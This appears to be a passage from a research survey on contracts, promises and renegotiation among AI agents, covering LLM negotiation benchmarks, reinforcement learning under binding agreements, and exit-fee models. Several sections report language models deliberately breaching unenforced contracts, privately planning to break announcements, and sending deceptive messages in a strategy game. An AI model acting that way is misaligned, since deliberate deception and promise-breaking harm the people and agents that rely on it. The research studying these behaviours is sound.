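Haiku, which broke only 1% of its promises across all the boards, got the highest possible score without a contract. A natural-language contract lowered its score by 31 points, and even a coded one lowered it by 5. Qwen-3-30B gained 37 points from a natural-language contract. The contracts replaced Haiku's good way of playing and Qwen-3-30B's bad one. This supports the explanation for Haiku and GPT-4.1, but three models on 20 boards, mostly with one run each, are too little evidence to confirm it.

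The judge may also have contributed by wrongly refusing moves, which could leave a player stuck. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among 1,155 moves that it had approved as covered by a contract, but that check did not include the moves it refused. Players also received a list to approve only when the contract was coded, and the list may have made the gaps easier to see. Giving players the same list while leaving enforcement to the judge would separate the effect of the list from that of the wording.

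Agents can also misjudge how far other commitments bind them. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept a promise even after its recipient released them from it, while larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they were released.

Contracts written as code can also have gaps. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

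### Writing contracts for an uncertain future

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in ContractSim, a less predictable setting than CT-Bench, where nothing unexpected happens on the board. A customer and a caterer negotiate deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. Over the next 11 weeks, the customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even weeks. They cannot communicate or renegotiate after signing, and nothing enforces the contract, so ContractSim measures what agents promise and whether they keep their promises voluntarily.

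To score contracts written in ordinary language, Sajja and colleagues treat each one as a constraint on joint policies, meaning pairs of policies with one for each party. A contract ω allows the set

Π(ω) = {π : the probability that π satisfies the terms of ω is at least 1 − ε}

where ε is 0.05. A contingent contract is one whose terms depend on what has happened so far. A contract is incomplete if it leaves several policies open or if events can make its terms impossible to satisfy.

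This definition makes it possible to compute how rational agents would act under a given contract. A rational complier earns as much as it can while keeping to the terms. A rational exploiter does whatever earns it the most against a complier, which in this game means delivering nothing or paying nothing. A rational conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops cooperating. A contract's value to each party is what that party would expect to earn if both were conditional compliers.

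Sajja and colleagues also built two models of negotiation for comparison. In one, both sides reveal everything they know, so the model shows the best contracts that honest parties could reach. In the other, each side keeps its information private, starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves in six environments. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Without uncertainty, some of their contracts were as good as those of the fully honest negotiators. But in one of the two environments with high uncertainty, only 3 of the 9 pairings produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. The simple negotiators with private information could still find such contracts.

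A deal can easily go wrong at the prices in that environment. A pizza is worth 12 dollars to the customer, and its ingredients cost 4 dollars without uncertainty. With high uncertainty, the ingredients cost 6 dollars on average, but only about three-quarters of an order arrives on average, so the real cost is about 8 dollars before spoilage. A soup costs about 3.30 dollars and is worth only 3, yet the customer needs at least one in every delivery week. A caterer that promises reliable deliveries also has to buy spare ingredients.

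Clauses about what happens after a shortfall could make such contracts safer, for example by reducing the next payment or by letting the caterer deliver the missing dishes later or substitute others. The agents included none of these clauses unless the prompt encouraged them to. The clauses they then added barely made the contracts more complete or more likely to be fulfilled, so the models apparently also had trouble writing useful ones.

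### Breaking a contract that nobody enforces

Sajja and colleagues then gave the models ready-made contracts to carry out with computed partners. When the partner was a conditional complier, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food, and it scored 366 on average, compared with 344 for a conditional complier in the same role.

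The models broke their contracts about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling the terms as when the chance was 55%, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain these breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' were deliberate. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering food once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

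Telling the agents not to break the contract first, or that a breach might lose them future deals, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%. Instructions to plan ahead had little effect. But with both of the prompt additions that reduced breaches, the models' scores as customers fell towards the conditional complier's, and their scores as caterers fell well below its scores. The conditional complier also keeps its promises, so the caterers' extra losses probably come from poor planning rather than honesty.

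Enforcement would have stopped customers from withholding the last payment. It would also have held agents to the 15.1% of their negotiated contracts that left at least one side worse off than no deal. Claude Opus 5's breach shows why a bound agent might want terms that let it leave or renegotiate.

Language models often break promises even in simple games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke public promises in about 57% of scenarios in one-shot games. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' private plans with their announcements in repeated games. Where deception was most common, agents had privately planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

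Promises that agents often break can still be useful. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players made non-binding deals in a conquest game based on Risk. The models kept 70% of their agreements and human players kept 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' private reasoning showed that they sent a deceptive message in about a fifth of their negotiations. Models that could negotiate won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% for those that couldn't. When models were prompted to deceive where necessary, the share of agreements they kept fell from 71% to 62% and their win rate rose to 32.7%. Their opponents evidently didn't punish deception enough to outweigh its benefits.

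Newer models behave very differently depending on whether an agreement is binding. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on a hold-up problem, using contracts that the experimenters wrote. A seller can spend 8,000 dollars to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10,000 to 22,000 dollars. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller does best to accept. But if the buyer must either pay a fixed price of 15,000 dollars or not buy at all, it will buy the adapted product and refuse the original, so the seller earns 7,000 dollars by adapting.

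All 288 sellers adapted under this binding option. None of the 864 sellers adapted when there was no contract, when the reference price was non-binding, or when the buyer could decline the option and name a new price. In an earlier laboratory study with people, 41.5% of sellers adapted without a contract and 67.2% adapted when the price was open to renegotiation. Removing the models' instructions to maximise profit hardly changed the results, so those instructions don't explain the contrast.

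### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

Repeated games, reputations and mediators can also support cooperation. *CoopEval* compares them with payment contracts in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually take over the population.

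| Mechanism | Average with equal shares of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' records and those of their past partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.321 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Payment contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and the agents then voted and decided whether to accept the winner. One good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good for each player as defection, whatever the others did. In a game where one player must trust another to share the returns on an investment, every model except Claude proposed such contracts only 50 to 67% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to hand their decisions to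 the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators until selection favoured stronger models.

In theory, repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in these games. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that they differ in how easily an agent can see what each one changes. A contract states the new payoffs, while a reputation requires an agent to work out what a stranger's record predicts. He cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of each mechanism, so a different voting procedure or a shared norm for judging records might change the ranking.

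Gains under contracts were also unequal, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.138, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude earned 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. According to *CoopEval*, Claude was sometimes too generous.

Contracts were less successful in the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). A trade always went through when both parties gave it to a mediator, but contracts only penalised a breach afterwards, and the agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Honest agents gained little from signing because they could trade directly without risking a penalty, and agents that had paid a penalty became less willing to sign again.

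## What happens to learning while an agreement is in force

While agents carry out a joint plan, they get no practice at acting without one. This matters for agents that learn by trial and error, because they may need thousands of rounds to find a good policy. Zhu and colleagues studied agents that propose joint plans and decide whether to commit to them. Their formulas for training each part of an agent show which parts keep learning during an agreement.

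### Why the fallback policy stops learning

Call the joint plan m and the joint action that the fallback policies would produce a. Q(s, m) and Q(s, a) are the returns an agent can expect from each in state s, including later rewards. The term 1[all commit] equals 1 if every agent commits and 0 if anyone declines. The agent's expected return is the average of

1[all commit] · Q(s, m) + (1 − 1[all commit]) · Q(s, a)

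In the current round, the agent's fallback policy πᵢ affects only the second term. Training therefore changes the policy in proportion to the average of

(1 − 1[all commit]) · Q(s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)

The last factor is the direction in which to adjust the policy's weights to make action aᵢ more likely. Multiplying it by Q(s, a) favours actions with high returns. The first factor is zero whenever everyone commits, so those rounds don't change the fallback policy. The policy also affects later rounds, but each later round contributes a term with the same first factor.

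Suppose two agents each commit 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both commit in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of rounds, so only 9.75% of rounds train their fallback policies. In larger groups a refusal is more likely, which leaves more practice:

| How often each agent commits | Rounds that train the fallback, two agents | Rounds that train the fallback, ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
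| 95% | 9.75% | 40.1% |
| 99% | 1.99% | 9.6% |

In Zhu and colleagues' public goods game, groups of two to ten agents accepted between 99.1% and 99.6% of plans. By the same reasoning, only one or two plays in a training batch of 256 would train the fallback. This freeze is an inference from the formula. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that it happens or measure its effects.

The lost practice probably did little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the fallback policies learned to defect every time. That game has one state and two actions, and while agents still choose at random whether to commit, they can practise their fallback policies in the three-quarters of rounds without an agreement. In a game with many states, the plan also affects which states the agents visit. In the game where two agents start at opposite ends of a row of squares, those with joint plans learned to stay put. If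 an agreement later broke down in the middle of the row, their fallback policies would have had little recent practice there.

### What the agents go on learning

The agents keep updating their proposal and commitment policies during an agreement. If a plan brings high returns, they become more likely to propose and accept it. They also keep updating their estimates of Q, but only from the returns that follow the joint actions they take. Under a plan to cooperate, they get new evidence only about mutual cooperation. A neural network produces the estimates, so those for other joint actions may still drift, with no rewards to correct them.

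Zhu and colleagues also trained agents that couldn't read each other's policies and had to estimate them. The update to an agent's model of its partner's fallback policy contains the same factor, 1 − 1[all commit], which is zero when all agents commit. So while an agreement is in force, the agent stops learning both how to act without one and how its partner would act without one.

Other forms of agreement restrict learning less. A mask that forbids only some actions, like a peace contract in Diplomacy, prevents the agent from learning about those actions, but it can still learn to choose better among the rest. Penalties, like those in the climate model of Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, let the agent keep learning its whole policy.

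### An old fallback can make a new agreement look good

An agent has a poor alternative to signing if its fallback policy stopped improving too early. Suppose a joint plan earns an agent 5 per round. Its fallback earns 3, but would earn 6 after another 100 rounds of practice. The agent compares 5 with 3 and signs, and the agreement then prevents it from practicing the fallback.

If the agent's earnings would rise steadily from 3 to 6 over 100 rounds of practice, it would average 4.5 during those rounds. It would earn 50 less in total than under the plan, then make up the difference over the next 50 rounds. With more than 150 rounds ahead, it should turn the plan down at first, but it doesn't know that its fallback could improve so much. If two agents each commit 95% of the time, they need more than 1,000 rounds to get those 100 rounds of practice.

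Zhu and colleagues' training penalty applies only to proposals that are worse than the fallback. It would not penalize a plan that yields 5 when the fallback earns 3, even though the agent could learn to earn 6.

An outdated fallback can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. Suppose two agents can earn 10 together, and each receives its disagreement payoff (what it could earn alone) plus half of what remains. If each could earn 4 alone, each gets 5. If agent 1 has not learned to earn more than 2 alone, it gets 4 and agent 2 gets 6. If agent 2 can instead make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, agent 1 gets only 2, whereas it would have gotten 4 with the better fallback.

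In a social dilemma, a stale fallback can instead make agreements look worse. Suppose both fallback policies in the Prisoner's Dilemma froze while they were still choosing at random. Without an agreement, each agent would average −1.5, compared with −2 once both had learned to defect. Agreeing to cooperate, which pays −1, would therefore look like a gain of 0.5 instead of 1. If only agent 1's fallback froze and agent 2 learned to defect, agent 1 would average −2.5 and agent 2 would average −1, so agent 2 would gain nothing by signing. The effect of a stale fallback thus depends on the game and on whose fallback is stale.

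Agents can keep practising their fallback policies by declining some plans at random, though they give up some reward in those rounds. Zhu and colleagues' training rewards random choices at first but phases out this reward, so agents get less practice as their agreements become reliable. Another option is to train the agents' play before they negotiate, as MOCA does. To measure how much the freeze matters, one could remove the commitment stage after training and compare the agents with others that had never had agreements.

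### A partner that holds still

Binding one agent can make learning easier for another, because the first agent's learning no longer makes the environment non-stationary. In *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, Airiau and Sen study repeated games in which players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. In their protocol, a player can commit to an action, which the other player sees before choosing its own.

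An agent that learns with the update rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q) can estimate rewards more accurately when an agreement binds its partner to one action. If the partner keeps changing its action, the agent needs a constant α. With α = 0.1, random variation in the rewards leaves the estimate no more accurate than a plain average of 19 rounds, however long the agent plays. If the partner is bound to one action for 1,000 rounds, the agent can set α = 1/n, where n is the number of times it has taken its own action, and so average all the rewards from that action. If it repeats the action for all 1,000 rounds, its typical error is about a seventh as large as with α = 0.1.

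Researchers already freeze partners' policies on purpose during training. To prepare agents for teamwork with people, *NestRL* (2026) trains them in levels. At each level, an agent learns with frozen partners from the level below, one chosen at random for each episode. Two agents that learn together can develop private signals that a new human partner wouldn't understand. A frozen partner can't learn to respond to a new signal, so the agent gains nothing by inventing one. *NestRL* proves that its agents develop no such signals if each level has at least two partners and one policy would work perfectly with all of them.

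An agreement that binds one agent and leaves the other free would create conditions similar to those in training methods that hold one agent's policy fixed while the other learns. If a joint plan fixes both agents' actions, neither can use what it learns to choose a better reply, though both can estimate the plan's value more accurately. Each agent also sees only how its partner behaves under the agreement, so a partner that has cooperated for 1,000 rounds because it had to may defect in the first round after the agreement ends.

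### Repeating an action on a schedule

Two agents can also take turns at keeping their behaviour fixed and adapting it, if they agree when to do each. The climbing game, a standard test of coordination, shows why this helps. Both agents receive the same reward, and neither sees the other's action. In this noisy version, each joint action produces one of two equally likely rewards, shown in brackets after their average.

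| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 (10 or 12) | −30 (5 or −65) | 0 (8 or −8) |
| Agent 1: B | −30 (5 or −65) | 7 (14 or 0) | 6 (12 or 0) |
| Agent 1: C | 0 (5 or −5) | 0 (5 or −5) | 5 (7 or 3) |

The agents do best if both play A. But while agent 2 is still choosing at random, A earns agent 1 an average of −6.3 and C earns it 1.7. C is also best for agent 2, so both tend to start with C. If agent 2 plays C, agent 1 does better with B, and once agent 1 plays B, agent 2 does better with B too. They then get stuck on B, with an average of 7, because an agent that tries A alone gets −30.

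Without noise, the agents could escape by judging each action by the highest reward it has produced, which would be 11 for A and 7 for B. Noise makes this method fail because the highest reward is then 14 for B and only 12 for A.

Commitment sequences solve the problem by letting the agents average the rewards of one joint action at a time:

1. The agents agree on a schedule that assigns future rounds to sequences. The rounds in a sequence don't have to be consecutive.
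2. At the start of a sequence, each agent privately picks an action. It repeats this action in every round of the sequence.
3. Each agent averages the rewards from the sequence. The partner has also been repeating its action, so the average belongs to a single joint action.
4. Each agent rates an action by the best average of any sequence in which it used that action, and increasingly picks the action with the highest rating.

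Once the agents have tried enough combinations, both rate A at about 11, B at about 7 and C at 5 or 6. They can therefore coordinate on A without seeing each other's actions. In experiments on noisy games with heavy penalties for mismatched actions, learners using such sequences almost always settled on the best joint action.

If the agents pick at random, both pick A in one sequence out of nine on average, so they need 26 sequences to have a 95% chance of both picking A at least once. With 20 rounds per sequence, there is a 0.6% chance that a sequence's average reward for joint action B, B exceeds 11. The 26 sequences take 520 rounds of exploration at an average reward of −3.4, compared with the 7 that ordinary learners can reach. If the agents then earn 11 per round instead of 7, they make up the difference after about 1,360 more rounds.

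The agreement fixes when the agents repeat their actions, but each agent chooses which action to repeat. It needs no enforcement because the agents share every reward, so neither gains by breaking the schedule. In a social dilemma, enforcing the schedule would not be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's best average reward is 0 for defecting and −1 for cooperating, so both agents would choose to defect even if their estimates were accurate.

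### Cooperation without an agreement

Some learners resolve that conflict without an agreement, by adapting to each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each payoff is 2 higher than in the version used earlier, so mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0. The agents' neural networks store information about the game so far, so the agents can adapt to a partner within a game while their weights stay fixed. Training updates the weights between games.

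Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out what kind of partner they had from its moves. They learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods.

Avoiding mutual defection depended on both the variety of partners and the agents' uncertainty about them. Agents that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection, as did agents that were told at the start of each game who they were playing.

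Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps, first training an agent only against the simple programs. This agent learned to recognise its partner's policy and switch to the best reply during the game. They froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation just worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the gain.

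Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the partner does best by always cooperating. It then averages 0.2 per round, and the extorter averages 1.4.

When two extorters play each other, each faces a partner that makes cooperation worthwhile. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, both cooperated more within games, and training reinforced this until they cooperated with each other. Pairs trained with the second method, a standard one called A2C, also moved towards cooperation at first, but some returned to defection, depending on the random starting point.

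These results show that learners don't always need a binding agreement to cooperate, though the evidence comes from one two-player game with many rounds. Learning to reciprocate also took a lot of experience. The first training method used about 80 million rounds, including 20 million between random programs before the agents started playing. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to use joint plans in the single-round game with about 1.3 million plays. Neither team tried to find the minimum amount of training needed, so the comparison is rough.

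### What binding takes away

Weis and colleagues' agents cooperate because each one's behaviour depends on what the other does. An agreement that fixes an agent's action removes this dependence. If only one agent is bound to cooperate for all 100 rounds, its partner does best by defecting every round, which gives the partner 2 per round and the bound agent −1. Similarly, when the trained agents played against simple programs, they defected often once they recognised one that didn't reciprocate.

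Stopping only the slower kind of learning, weight updates, can also be dangerous. The extorted agent could still adapt during a game, but its weights were frozen while its partner's kept changing. An agreement that suspends only one agent's training could expose that agent to extortion too. Language-model agents with fixed weights may face the same risk whenever they deal repeatedly with an agent that is still training.

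If a joint plan binds both agents, they avoid extortion and get the full benefit of cooperating from the first round. But they don't learn how to respond to a partner that is free to defect. When the plan ends, they may do no better than the agents that trained without varied partners. In Zhu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, more practice would not have solved this, because the fallback policies take only the current state as input, and it doesn't include the partner's last move.

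An agreement could instead bind an agent to a rule such as tit-for-tat, so that its actions still depend on its partner's. The bound agent could not learn a better rule while the agreement lasted, but its partner would gain nothing from trying to extort it.

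## When conditions change after signing: fixed terms, exit and renegotiation

Suppose an agreement fixes two agents' actions for 100 rounds. Each earns 3 per round until conditions change after round k, and 1 per round from then on. Without the agreement, each would earn 2 per round before the change. Free agents can adapt, so they would earn 2.5 per round after it. The totals for each agent are:

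bound: 3k + (100 − k) = 100 + 2k

free: 2k + 2.5(100 − k) = 250 − 0.5k

Being bound is better only if k is above 60. If the change comes after round 40, a bound agent earns 180 and a free one earns 230.

The parties can also set a fee in advance for leaving the agreement. An agent that leaves as soon as conditions change after round 40 then earns 3 per round for 40 rounds and 2.5 per round for 60, a total of 270 minus the fee. Signing is better than not signing if the fee is under 40. If the fee is between 40 and 90, leaving is still better than staying, but the agent would have earned more by never signing.

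An agent usually doesn't know k when it signs. If the change is equally likely to come at any point, a bound agent earns 200 on average and a free one 225. An exit option lets the agent leave after an early change and stay after a late one. Leaving gains it 1.5 per remaining round, so a fee of 30 is worth paying only if more than 20 rounds remain. With this option, signing earns more on average than staying free at any fee below about 63. This limit is higher than 40 because the change may come late, when the agent has already gained from the agreement and has little reason to leave.

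These figures apply to an agent that notices the change at once and immediately plays well on its own. The agent loses 1.5 for each round of delay, and it would earn less after leaving if its fallback policy became outdated during the agreement. The figures also leave out the partner, who may lose when the agent leaves.

### Promising a result and leaving the method open

An agent may not need to leave if the agreement fixes only what its partner relies on. A robot can promise to free up a tool by a certain time without promising what it will do until then. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, define such a promise by a set of states Φ, a deadline T and a probability p. The agent knows that it is in one of several possible environments, but not which one. In every one of them, its policy has to satisfy

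P(the state at time T is in Φ) ≥ p

Within this limit, the agent can change its behaviour as it learns. Zhang and colleagues judge its policy by regret, which is the difference between the most an agent could earn in an environment if it kept the promise and knew the environment from the start, and what the policy earns there. They look for the policy whose largest regret across environments is smallest.

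Their simplest example has two states, A and B. In each state, the agent knows the reward for one action but has to try the other to learn its reward.

| | Known action pays | Unknown action pays |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| State B | 3 | 0, 2 or 4 |

Moving between the states takes one step and gives no reward. The agent starts in A and promises to be there at the deadline with probability 1.

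With a deadline of 13 steps, an agent that fixed its whole plan in advance had a maximum regret of 22, while one that kept revising its plan had a maximum regret of 5. The revising agent's regret was highest when the unknown action earned 1 in A and 0 in B. An agent that knew these rewards would move to B, earn 3 on each of 11 steps and move back, for a total of 33. The revising agent instead tries the unknown action in A, moves to B, tries the unknown action there, takes the known action nine times and moves back, for a total of 28. Because it tries each unknown action only once, its maximum regret was also 5 with a deadline of 7 steps, compared with 10 for the agent with the fixed plan.

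An agent whose joint plan lists every move is in the same position as the agent with the fixed plan. In this example, an agent that promises only the result avoids most of that loss and gives its partner the same guarantee.

Revising a plan is harder when an agent has promised only a probability of success. Suppose it has promised to reach a state with probability 0.8, and bad luck leaves it where no plan has that high a chance. It hasn't broken its promise, because the 0.8 was an average over good and bad luck. Zhang and colleagues let such an agent adopt a new plan if that plan is at least as likely to succeed from there as the old one, so the partner's guarantee still holds.

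The method needs a complete list of the environments the agent might face, so it doesn't protect against a change that nobody thought to list. It also works only if the promised result remains worth having, because the agent has to deliver the tool on time even if the partner no longer needs it.

### Terms that follow the rewards

Changes can also make an agreement's transfers the wrong size. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, requiring a defector to transfer 1.5 makes cooperation the better choice. If all the payoffs double but the transfer stays at 1.5, an agent gains 2 by defecting and still has 0.5 of that after the transfer, so learners will drift back to defection even though the agreement is still in force.

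Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied this problem in agents that reward and penalise each other while they learn. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R and the payoff for mutual defection P. When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. One earlier method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, and it supports cooperation only if

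x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

With the usual payoffs, x has to be at least 1. If the payoffs grow tenfold, it has to be at least 10.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with the difference between the agents' rewards. With two agents it works like this:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to the other.
2. The other agent subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
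3. The first agent adds this difference to the reward it learns from, and the second subtracts it.

If one agent keeps defecting while the other cooperates, the defector reports 0, and the cooperator, which has been averaging −3, sends back −3. The defector then learns from a reward of −3 and the cooperator from a reward of 0. This in effect swaps their payoffs, which makes cooperation the better action whatever the partner does. If all the payoffs double, the difference doubles too, and nobody has to reset anything.

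Altmann and colleagues tested both methods on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a 12-player version of Harvest. During training, they made everyone's rewards grow steadily, shrink towards zero, jump in steps or oscillate. DRIVE maintained cooperation under the first three changes. When rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped as they came close to zero and then recovered. With fixed tokens, cooperation declined in every case except steadily growing rewards in Harvest, sometimes to below the level of learners with no incentives at all.

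DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. The tests changed only the size of the rewards, never which behaviour was best for the group. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 instead of 0, the pair would earn a total of 1 per round by taking turns to defect, compared with −2 from mutual cooperation. Under DRIVE, each agent would still do best to cooperate every time. Terms that follow the rewards can adjust to changes in their size, but they can't redirect the agents when a different behaviour becomes best for the group.

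### Paying to leave

The parties could instead write a clause for every possible change. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why this is difficult. The parties don't know everything that might happen, the number of combinations of events grows very quickly, and sometimes only one side can see that an event has occurred and may lie about it. The language models in ContractSim rarely wrote such clauses, even for an obvious event like a failed delivery. An exit fee avoids all three problems because each agent decides for itself whether to pay and doesn't have to prove anything.

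In Sandholm and Lesser's model, a contractor pays a contractee to do a task, and either can leave by paying the other a fee. After they sign, each privately receives an outside offer. The contractor may find someone cheaper, and the contractee may find a job that pays more.

Suppose the contractor's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the contractee's outside pay anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the contractor expects to pay 50 and the contractee expects to earn 55. No fixed price can satisfy both, because the contractor would accept at most 50 and the contractee at least 55. But both gain from a contract at 52.5 that lets the contractor leave for a fee of 26.25 and the contractee for a fee of 30. On average, the contractor then pays 44.94 and the contractee earns 59.81.

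The parties gain because they can use the contract when their outside offers are poor and leave it when the offers are good. The fees can't create this gain, since one party receives whatever the other pays.

Exit fees can also improve on an existing fixed contract. Suppose the parties have agreed on a price of 60. They raise it to 65, let the contractor leave for a fee of 10 and don't let the contractee leave. The contractor will leave whenever its outside price is below 55. If it stays, the contractee gets 65. If it leaves, the contractee gets the fee of 10 and an outside job that pays 55 on average, which is also 65. The contractor pays 65 in 45% of cases. In the other 55%, it pays the fee and an average outside price of 27.5. Its average cost is 49.9, so it saves about 10 while the contractee gains 5. This works because the fee covers the contractee's average loss, so the contractor benefits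 from leaving only when the pair gains on average. Sandholm and Lesser prove that such an improvement exists for any fixed contract if the contractor's outside price could be lower than the contractee's average outside pay and the contractee's outside offers have an upper limit.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

When both sides can leave a contract, each has a reason to wait, because a party that leaves alone pays the other a fee. Sandholm and Lesser call this strategic breach. In the contract with a price of 52.5, the contractor would save money by leaving at any outside price below 26.25. In equilibrium, it leaves only below 20.50, because there is an 18% chance that the contractee will leave and pay the fee. The contractee waits for an offer of 90.24, although anything above 82.50 would cover its fee.

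The contractor and contractee therefore sometimes keep a contract that both would rather leave. On average, the contractee's earnings exceed the contractor's costs by 5 without a contract and by 14.87 with the contract. The difference would be 20.15 if the parties could see both offers and left whenever that raised their total. If they decide in turn, the second party no longer has a reason to wait, but the first has an even stronger one.

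Exit fees may not help if one side's alternatives disappear while it is bound. Suppose the contractee has to turn down an outside job to sign and can't get it back. A contractor that leaves pays someone else to do the task, and the contractee has no work. Sandholm and Lesser prove that in this case exit fees can't make a deal possible if no fixed price would, and can't improve on a fixed price that suits both sides. A learning agent whose fallback policy is out of date is in a similar position, because its partner's exit leaves it with less than it could have earned by not signing.

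The results also assume that both parties know how likely each outside offer is. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a contractee turns down a job worth 55 for a contract at 60 with an exit fee of 10. It believes the contractor's outside prices run from 50 to 150, so it expects the contractor to stay. The prices actually run from 0 to 100, so the contractor leaves half the time. The contractee has no other work by then, so it averages 35. An agent that is still learning about its market could easily make this mistake.

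### Learning when to leave

An agent can also learn from experience what it loses by leaving an agreement. In *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation* (Das, Grosz and Pfeffer, 2002), a group gives each of its agents a task at every step, and each agent also receives an outside offer. An agent that drops its task for the offer damages its own reputation and the group's, and both reputations affect what it earns from later tasks.

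For an agent that looks one step ahead, the best rule is a simple cutoff. It should drop the task if the offer is worth more than the task by at least

v = β(1 − γ)δ/(1 − δ)

Here β is the effect of the agent's reputation on its pay, 1 − γ is how much one default lowers that reputation, and δ is the weight the agent gives to future income. The agent can use this rule without knowing its current reputation.

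When all the agents used the same cutoff, they earned the most at an intermediate value. Some outside offers were so valuable that everyone did better if agents occasionally broke their commitments. But in mixed groups, agents with a cutoff of 1 always earned more than agents with a cutoff of 4.5. Choosing when to leave was therefore a social dilemma, because everyone earned more when more of the group used 4.5.

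Das and colleagues then let agents learn the cutoff. A learner keeps one running estimate of its reward over the five steps after it drops a task and another for the five steps after it keeps one. It uses the difference to estimate how much reward it loses by dropping a task. With nine partners that used a fixed cutoff of 2, a learner earned 2.25 per step, about the same as with the best fixed cutoff (2.26). When all ten agents learned at once, they earned 1.98 each, no better than the 1.99 they earn if they all take every outside offer that beats their task.

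Das and colleagues attribute the poor result to differences between the agents' estimates. Free-riding probably contributed too. In a group of ten, one agent's defaults have little effect on the group's reputation, so each agent would have defaulted often even with accurate estimates. Two agents learning together did better, earning 2.14 each.

In another test, five agents started with a cutoff of 2. One began learning immediately, and the others kept the cutoff fixed until they began learning, at intervals of 2,000 steps. All five ended up defaulting on 77 to 79% of their opportunities and earned about the same. Following a fixed rule for thousands of steps did no lasting harm here, though each agent had only one number to learn.

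A fee could stop the free-riding. Das and colleagues estimate that each default harms the group by about 2, so charging an agent 2 per default would make it behave roughly as if it used 2 as its cutoff. They note that a fixed fee limits agents' ability to find better solutions, particularly if the environment changes. If a default later harmed the group by only 0.5, a fee of 2 would make agents keep turning down offers that would make everyone better off.

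### Agreements that expire

An agreement with a fixed term needs no exit fee. If the 100-round agreement had ended after round 50 and conditions changed after round 40, the agent would have earned 120 in the first 40 rounds, 10 in the next 10 and 125 in the last 50. The total of 255 is more than it would have earned by staying bound for all 100 rounds or by never signing. With shorter terms, the agents lose less after a change but have to negotiate more often. A change comes halfway through a term on average, so with ten-round terms an agent would lose about 7.5 from the change, plus whatever it spends on each negotiation.

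Governments face the same trade-off when they write treaties. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models two states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them and can find out only by trying the agreement. They choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements, with a renegotiation in between to correct the division.

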